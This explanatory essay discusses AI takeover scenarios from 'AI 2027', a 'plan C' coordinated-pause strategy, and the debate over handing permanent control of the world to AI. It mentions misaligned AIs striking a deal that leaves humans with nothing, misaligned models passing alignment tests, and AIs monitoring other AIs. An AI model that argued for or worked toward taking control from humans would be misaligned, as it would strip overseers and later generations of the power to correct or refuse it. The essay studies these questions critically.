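Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises "plan C", Alexander's name for a real strategy that resembles the slowdown ending. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously race to gain as long a lead as possible. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, work on making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander prefers this to SURA (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness), in which worried employees quit and warn the public.

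Buterin objects that the plan has the same result as an openly domineering one, because every company can believe that it is the good one and should win, so if they all follow the plan, they all race. He has only medium confidence in his argument, and Alexander has a serious reply, since a careful company that stops on its own may just leave the lead to a careless one. But a pause can't last longer than the company's lead. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading public ones, which isn't long to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years without success.

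### Why a detailed story can mislead

A scenario like *AI 2027* shows that a series of events is possible, with each step following plausibly from the one before. But it is little evidence of how likely the whole series is, because every step has to happen. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about a 12 percent chance.

Readers tend to mistakenly find a story more believable when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as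 high, although the second outcome is only one way for the first to happen.

An ending can still be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. Humans could lose control, as they do in the race ending, without a company called OpenBrain, a ten-person committee or a virus. It could happen in many other ways, each of them unlikely. To estimate the total probability, you would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes, including those nobody has thought of. *Paths to extreme power concentration* attempts this only for futures in which AIs obey somebody.

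Scenarios are more useful for finding out what an outcome depends on. If the committee in *AI 2027* voted to slow down but the new models were still misaligned, the two AIs would make the same deal a few months later, and humans would still end up with nothing. Slowing down helps only if it gives researchers enough time to align the models, so the slowdown ending should not much reassure someone who thinks alignment will take 20 years.

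### Giving control away

In both endings of *AI 2027*, humans mean to stay in charge. They might instead decide to put AIs in charge for good. Alexander defended this idea in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he separates two views that critics often treat as one:

- **Successionism** holds that AIs should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects it.
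- **Handoverism** holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible.

The two cases differ in whose interests count. Humans might have equally little power in both, but a handover is meant to leave them healthy and rich.

Alexander describes five versions of handover. In the last, called "God", people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The biologist and writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander prefers this version, and she wonders how anyone could establish that an AI was safe enough for it.

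A simple calculation shows why her question matters. Suppose half of the AIs that developers might build are aligned, and a test passes all of those but also a tenth of the misaligned ones. An AI that passes then has a 91 percent chance of being aligned. If only a tenth of the AIs are aligned to begin with, that chance falls to 53 percent. Even in the first case, the 9 percent chance that the AI is misaligned might be acceptable for a decision that people could reverse, but a handover is meant to be final. An aligned AI could also change after passing. If its values had a 1 percent chance of going wrong each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 40 percent.

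Teslo's main objection applies even if the AI stays benevolent. People would be comfortable but would no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. According to EconoTimes' summary of her argument, *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), a permanent transfer of authority could also take the choice away from later generations, who would inherit an income but no political say.

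A supporter of handover could answer that an aligned AI would care whether people want to make their own decisions, and could leave many decisions to them, perhaps more than governments do now. But people would still need the AI's permission, which may be enough for someone who mainly wants a good life but can't satisfy anyone who wants the power to say no to the AI.

Some people expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Teslo quotes an employee at a leading AI company who said it wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more. She estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies.

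That estimate comes from conversations rather than a survey, and she had many of those conversations during her first few weeks in San Francisco. People with striking opinions are easier to remember, and those who are resigned to a handover may answer very differently from those who welcome one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim than holding "some version" of the idea.

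### Amodei's denial and the missing alternative

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies in late November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AIs, and that executives elsewhere opposed this. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against people losing control.

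Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security.

Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial. He thinks it's reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, talked about expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. That remark is better evidence of Brown's views than of Amodei's, and Brown could expect a handoff without wanting one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts Amodei's denial. He finds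 that it matches Amodei's earlier public statements, and the closest thing to a counterexample he could find was a company slide from 2023.

Anthropic's actions may matter more than Amodei's beliefs. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Mowshowitz points out that everyone who uses an AI coding agent lets it make some decisions. That becomes a handover only when people can no longer take those decisions back, and a company could reach that point without choosing to. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar drift across whole societies "gradual disempowerment."

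Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but he thinks the alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would soon collapse. If humans keep control of superintelligent AIs, for example, somebody has to decide which humans, and the groups that rely more on their AIs may outcompete those that stop to check every decision. The only other plan he considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligence.

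This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control. It is a weak argument for handover, because a plan can be bad even if nobody has a better one, and a handover to a misaligned AI would rule out finding one later. Refusing to build superintelligence is also hard to sustain, since every country and company would have to keep refusing.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has proposed that people use AI to monitor other AIs and keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones never become dangerous. He admits that this will fail at the current pace and would need a limit on how fast AI improves, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Amodei has also said that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits. Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, wants governments to start by requiring companies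 to report how much of their AI research already runs without people.
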